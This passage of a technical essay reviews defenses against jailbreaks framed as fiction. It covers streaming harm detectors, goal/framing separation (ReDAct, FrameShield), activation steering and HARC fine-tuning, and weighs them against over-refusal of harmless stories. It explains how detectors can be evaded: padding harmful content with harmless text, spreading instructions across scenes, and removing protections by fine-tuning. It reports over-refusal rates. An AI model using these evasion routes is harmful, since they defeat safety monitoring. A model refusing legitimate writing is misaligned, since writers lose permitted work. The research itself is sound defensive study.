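The moving average illustrates this trade-off. Suppose ordinary narrative scores −4, a dangerous passage scores +4 and the threshold is +2. With a = 0.1, the running score first exceeds the threshold at the fourteenth dangerous token. With a = 0.5, it does so at the third. But the faster setting is also more prone to false alarms. If a single lurid word in ordinary narrative scored +20, the running score would jump to +8 with the faster setting and trigger an alarm, but would rise only to −1.6 with the slower one.

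He and colleagues tried settings from 0.1 to 0.7, and the slowest gave the best results. Their comparison measures how well the scores separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones, but not how soon the detector would stop a reply. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier raised an alarm at any point in the reply, and they note that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. An alarm on the last line of a recipe would count as a block even if the user had already read the rest.

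A test for fiction should record whether the detector raises an alarm and how much usable content appears before it does. Holding back the last few dozen tokens from the user would give the detector time to gather evidence, but it would slightly delay the output. It wouldn't help if the dangerous detail were spread across a chapter, with one ingredient in each scene, because the running score would fall between scenes and might never exceed the threshold. Catching this would require a slower check of the whole story, perhaps by a text classifier.

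Attackers can exploit the same weakness. He and colleagues warn that someone who knows how the detector works could surround harmful content with harmless text to weaken the signal, and a story provides plenty of harmless text.

### Training models on the safety of their replies

Developers can also train the model itself with a focus on its replies. OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025 and describes it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier refusal training taught models to comply or refuse based largely on the request. The newer method scores the reply, penalizing content that breaks OpenAI's policies, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewarding safe replies for being helpful. This encourages a model to write the drug cook's scene without the recipe, where it might once have refused the whole request.

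If the training works, the request will predict the reply even less well, because more requests with a harmful goal will produce a harmless scene. A prompt-side probe would still flag those requests and would often interrupt harmless replies. The training still needs a good grader. If the grader marks grim description as usable help, the model will learn to write milder fiction. If it misses instructions in dialogue, the model may learn to have characters recite them.

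## Can the goal be separated from the framing?

Developers could try to remove the story's effect from the activations before a probe scores them, instead of waiting for the model's reply. If one part of the activations reflected only the goal and another only the framing, a probe applied to the goal part would give a harmful request the same score whether it was stated plainly or placed in a story.

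*Hiding in Plain Text* tries to separate the goal from the framing in eight open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Surprisingly, its detector uses the framing part instead of the goal part.

### A prompt as goal plus framing

The paper treats every prompt as a combination of a goal and a framing, and borrows a formula from research on how wording affects people's choices. Each goal has points for and against it, such as usefulness and risk, and the framing determines how much each point counts. The model complies if the weighted total exceeds a threshold:

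total = Σ (weight from the framing × value from the goal)

Suppose a request scores +2 for usefulness and −3 for risk, and the model complies if the weighted total is above 0. If both weights are 1, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If a film-script framing raises the usefulness weight to 1.5 and lowers the risk weight to 0.5, the total is 3 − 1.5 = +1.5 and the model complies, although the goal is the same.

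Separating the goal from the framing is a way of thinking about jailbreaks rather than a measurement of what happens inside a model. It also assumes that a new framing leaves the goal unchanged, which is hard to guarantee when someone rewrites the prompt.

### Pairs that share one factor

GoalFrameBench is a set of prompts for teaching a system what goal and framing mean. Many pairs of prompts in it share a goal but not a framing, or a framing but not a goal. The set started with jailbreaks written by PAIR and harmless requests from public test sets. GPT-4.1 then wrote up to 10 versions of each prompt with the same goal in new framings, and up to 10 with the same framing and new goals. Including the goals stated without framing, the set has 6,269 prompts, which form 86,824 pairs with a shared goal and 89,419 with a shared framing.

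The harmless prompts include fiction, such as a novelist's request for a chapter in which colleagues discuss how to get home safely after drinking. But each label comes from the goal that the researchers gave GPT-4.1 to rewrite, and the rewritten prompt doesn't always keep that goal. One harmless goal was to describe how certain cults had indoctrinated people. In the rewritten prompt, a thriller writer asks for a recruiter's manipulation techniques step by step, and the answer could be usable in real life. Another goal, to write a post explaining how to bribe a university official, was harmful, but the rewritten prompt asks only for a letter in which a worried parent seeks advice.

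A detector trained or tested on such pairs may be marked wrong for correctly detecting that the framing changed how harmful the request is. Grading replies to the framed prompts would show which labels are still correct.

### Splitting the activations

ReDAct is a small neural network attached to one layer of a model whose own weights don't change. It turns each activation vector h into two shorter vectors, v_g for the goal and v_f for the framing. Training minimizes the sum of three penalties.

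The contrastive penalty pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal and pushes apart those of prompts that don't. For one pair, it is

penalty = −log [exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + Σ exp(bⱼ/τ))]

Here a is the dot product of the two matching goal vectors, each bⱼ is the dot product with the goal vector of a prompt that has a different goal, and τ is a constant, set to 0.1. With only one non-matching prompt, the penalty is about 0.05 if a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, and about 3.05 if a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. The penalty for the framing vectors is computed the same way, using the pairs that share a framing.

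The orthogonality penalty is the average of (v_g·v_f)², which is zero when the two vectors are always perpendicular. It has half the weight of the others. For the reconstruction penalty, a second network reconstructs h from v_g and v_f, and the penalty is the squared distance between h and the reconstruction. This penalizes ReDAct for discarding information.

### Why the researchers don't want complete separation

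*Hiding in Plain Text* aims for a small overlap between the two parts, which it calls controlled leakage. One practical reason is that if training pushes too hard for perpendicular vectors, it may do worse on the other two penalties and lose information about how goal and framing interact, which a detector could use.

The other reason is that some goals suit certain framings better than others. A request to disable antivirus software fits a security consultant's assignment better than a bedtime story, so the framing is evidence about the goal. The researchers conclude that the two vectors can't be perfectly perpendicular.

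Perpendicular vectors can carry the same information, so ReDAct's orthogonality penalty alone can't keep the goal out of the framing vector. Suppose a number x encodes the goal, and ReDAct outputs the goal vector v_g = (x, 0) and the framing vector v_f = (0, x). Their dot product is always zero, yet x can be read from either vector. The contrastive penalty helps because it favors similar framing vectors for prompts with different goals. The researchers also add an adversarial classifier to reduce the leakage further.

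η², the share of the variation in each part that a factor explains, measures how well the split separated the goal from the framing. In seven of the eight models, the goal explains 30% to 44% of the variation in the goal part, and the framing explains 14% to 24%. The framing part is less distinct, since the framing explains 22% to 29% of its variation and the goal explains 18% to 20%. For the eighth model, Mistral 7B, the paper gives two conflicting sets of values, and in one the goal explains slightly more of the variation in the framing part than the framing does.

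The two factors also peak at different layers. The researchers examined only the second half of each network, since early layers mostly reflect surface features of the text. ReDAct learned faster on layers near the output, possibly because goal and framing are easier to separate there, though the researchers call this explanation speculative.

### Looking for unusual framings

The FrameShield detector learns what harmless framings look like and flags prompts that differ from them. It takes the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts and finds the directions in which they vary. It rescales each direction by its typical variation and sets aside the main directions, which account for 80% of the total variation. For a new prompt, it adds up the squared deviations in the remaining directions.

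Suppose harmless prompts vary in three directions, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 0.5. The first direction accounts for 88% of the variation, so FrameShield leaves it out of the score. If a prompt differs from the average by 3, 2 and 1, dividing by the standard deviations gives 1, 2 and 2, and the prompt scores 2² + 2² = 8. A prompt that differs by 9, 1 and 0.5 scores only 2, although it is further from the average overall. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the score's expected distribution, about 6 in this example, so only the first prompt triggers an alarm.

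One version of FrameShield uses the model's final layer, and another uses the layer that best separates 125 harmless prompts from 125 harmful ones. The researchers compared both with JBShield, an earlier detector that checks the activations for concepts associated with toxicity and jailbreaks.

They report accuracy and F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but not the rates of misses and false alarms. If half of the test prompts were harmful, both rates can be calculated from accuracy and F1. The published values fit that assumption, because a harmful share outside roughly 47% to 52% would make at least one of the calculated counts negative. The rates below are estimates, and rounding in the published figures could move them by about six points.

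| Model | JBShield accuracy | Final layer: accuracy | Misses | False alarms | Selected layer: accuracy | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 58% | 2% | 82% | 80% | 25% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 32% | 4% | 76% | 47% | 1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 67% | 1% | 65% | 81% | 29% | 9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 76% | 10% | 38% | 81% | 13% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 79% | 40% | 2% | 76% | 47% | 1% |
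| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 66% | 3% | 65% | 74% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 34% | 8% | 94% | 7–13% | 0–7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 76% | 28% | 20% | 89% | 20–23% | 0–4% |

FrameShield is usually more accurate than JBShield, but opposite errors can produce similar accuracies. The final-layer version seems to flag most harmless prompts in three models and to miss about a third or more of the harmful ones in three others. The threshold should flag about 5% of harmless prompts, so the scores in several models evidently don't follow the expected distribution.

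The paper also reports accuracies of 81% to 97% for the final-layer version on the original PAIR jailbreaks, but these figures overstate how well it detects harmful prompts. For Mistral, an accuracy of 92% with an F1 of 0.64 is possible only if at most about 16% of the test prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged nothing would be at least 84% accurate.

### What FrameShield would mean for writers

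The test data included harmless goals in fictional framings, but the results don't include a separate false-alarm rate for them. Most of these prompts also imitate jailbreaks, with an elaborate assignment and a disclaimer that the text is only for fiction. FrameShield may treat a writer's plain request for a grim chapter as more or less ordinary than these prompts, depending on how much ordinary fiction its reference set contains.

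More fundamentally, a detector based only on framing can't tell a harmful story request from a harmless one. Suppose the framing part contained no information about the goal, and FrameShield flagged 70% of prompts in a certain novelist framing. It would flag harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, so it would miss 30% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 70% of the harmless ones. At any threshold, the miss rate and false-alarm rate within that framing would add up to 100%, which is no better than guessing.

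Adding fiction to the reference set would therefore reduce false alarms on stories but also let through harmful requests in the same framings. FrameShield can do better only if harmful and harmless requests use the framing differently or some information about the goal leaks into its score. One test suggests that leakage may matter. When the test prompts came from goal categories missing from the reference set, the selected-layer version's accuracy fell from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 81% to 59% on Vicuna 13B. A score that depended only on framing should be less sensitive to the goal. In three other models, however, accuracy rose by 6 or 7 points.

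Even the intended 5% false-alarm rate would be too high for many services. If fiction made up 34% of a service's traffic, as it does in WildChat, and nearly all the false alarms fell on harmless fiction, FrameShield would flag about 15% of the stories.

Detectors could use the split in ways that help writers more. A harmfulness probe could score the goal part, so an unusual framing would affect the score less. The service could use the framing part to identify requests for fiction and correct for any shift the framing causes in the probe's scores. Neither use would work unless the split also worked on framings outside ReDAct's training data. The probe trained with opposite-day examples still failed in long conversations, so training on some framings doesn't guarantee success on others.

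### Restoring refusal by editing activations

Developers can also leave the detector unchanged and try to make the model refuse harmful requests regardless of framing. Chowdhury and colleagues tried two ways of editing the activations at the assistant-start tokens, which come just before the model's reply.

Their repair edit restores the part of the difference between harmful and harmless requests that a role-play wrapper removes. It could make Llama refuse every wrapped request, but the researchers tested it only on the harmful requests they had used to build it.

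Scenario steering had a stricter test. The researchers calculated the average activations for harmful requests with the wrapper's closing instructions, and again with the scenario added. They subtracted the second average from the first, multiplied the result by 2 to 4 depending on the model, and added it to the activations for 258 other requests. These are the changes in percentage points, averaged over two wrappers and two layers tested separately:

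| Model | Without a persona: harmful help | Refusal | With a persona: harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | −14.1 | +18.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | −68.1 | +79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | −10.1 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

When the wrapper included a persona, the edit worked well only in Gemma. The same edit raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

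It isn't surprising that the edit increases refusals of harmless requests, because it adds the same vector to every prompt. If refusal depended on a linear score w·h, adding a vector v would raise the score by w·v for harmful and harmless requests alike, leaving the gap between them unchanged, as in the common shift described earlier. The repair edit also adds one fixed vector, so it would probably increase refusals of harmless requests too. Real models aren't linear, so the effect can differ between prompts, but the vector added in each edit doesn't depend on the goal.

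However, the harmless requests in this experiment are a poor guide to how much the edit would hurt novelists. With the military wrapper, 81.8% of Gemma's replies to them were already repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before the edit, and only 9.3% contained useful, safe help. After the edit at one layer, Gemma refused all of them, but 43.4% of its replies also offered useful help. Some of the new refusals may be justified, because the wrappers include a request for operational detail about an adversary. A novelist would lose much more if the edit made the model refuse a harmless story that it would otherwise write well.

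### Tying refusal to harm

Chua and colleagues instead change the model's weights, using a fine-tuning method called HARC. They had found that some persona prompts score high on the model's harmfulness direction but low on its refusal direction. HARC trains the model so that harmful requests score high on both directions and harmless requests score low on both.

For a harmful request, let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activations at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the similarity between those at the last template token and the refusal direction. The penalty is

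max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

It is zero once both similarities reach the margin of 0.5. A persona prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 gets a penalty of 0 + 0.4, so training pushes it towards refusal. For a harmless request, the penalty is

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

which pushes any positive similarity down towards zero. The same penalties apply to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. HARC also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and a heavily weighted term keeps its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

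The researchers tested four kinds of jailbreak, with GPT-4o rating the harm in each reply from 1 to 5. They rescaled the average rating to run from 0 to 1, so the attack scores below aren't simply the share of attacks that worked:

| | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasive rewrites | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
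| DeepInception | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| **Average attack score** | **0.430** | **0.092** | **0.632** | **0.133** |
| Safe XSTest questions refused | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Harmless CoCoNot requests refused | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The average attack score fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. DeepInception, the fictional jailbreak, almost stopped working. That is encouraging for defending against harmful requests in fiction, but DeepInception is only one published attack. The test didn't include the persona jailbreak DAN, although DAN's activations moved into the harmful region after training.

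HARC helped least against CodeAttack because CodeAttack's prompts score low on both directions, leaving little harm signal to strengthen. Fiction could cause the same problem if working dangerous content into a plot weakens the model's harm signal, as PAIR's rewriting does. But HARC still reduced PAIR's success considerably, so it can work even when the request's harm signal is weak.

Neither over-refusal test gives a separate result for fiction or role-play. Over-refusal also rose in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 6.5% on XSTest questions and from 2.0% to 7.4% on CoCoNot requests. In Qwen2.5-72B, it rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on CoCoNot.

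The coupling isn't the main reason for the low refusal rates in the smaller models. Training Llama only to write refusals made it refuse 23.9% of the safe XSTest questions. Adding the term that preserves replies to harmless requests lowered the rate to 6.5%, and the full method lowered it to 3.5%. The preserving term is learned from ordinary chats in the UltraChat dataset, so it may protect replies to dark fiction less well.

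HARC could turn a probe's false alarm into a refusal. Suppose a murder scene scores 0.4 for harmfulness because of its vocabulary, but before HARC training, the model writes it because its refusal score is low. If HARC trains the model to refuse at that harmfulness score, it will refuse to write the scene. Including such scenes among the harmless training examples would lower their harmfulness scores, but it could also lower the scores of scenes that contain real instructions.

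Combining HARC with a probe may give less protection than their separate results suggest. Fine-tuning brings the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together in the trained layers. A framing that suppresses one signal may then suppress the other, so the probe could miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse. Developers would also have to retrain or at least recheck the probe, since the activations used to train it came from the original model.

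Anyone with the model's weights can also easily remove the protection. Further training on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama to its original behavior. Chua and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about HARC and designed their prompts to avoid it.

### What each method would need to show

All these methods need the crossed test, which uses the same stories and personas for harmful and harmless requests. Graders should label the finished prompts and replies, since rewriting a request can change its goal.

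The key result for FrameShield is how much more often it flags harmful requests than harmless ones within each framing. If it flags both equally often, it is detecting the framing, however accurate it looks overall. The researchers should also test whether a probe on ReDAct's goal part gives more stable scores than one on the original activations. The framings in this test must be new to ReDAct, and human writers should supply some of them, because GPT-4.1's stories may share a style.

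Researchers need to choose the settings for repair and scenario steering on one set of requests and test them on another, applying the edit to every prompt. They can't measure refusal alone, because a method that replaces a harmless scene with a refusal makes the model less useful without making it safer. Graders should record whether the reply gives harmful help and whether it fulfils the harmless part of the request.

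HARC needs the same grading before and after fine-tuning, especially in the larger models, where over-refusal rose. It also needs enough harmless stories to measure a low refusal rate. If a model refused none of 300 independent stories, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Drafts of one novel are not independent, so 300 of them would tell us much less.
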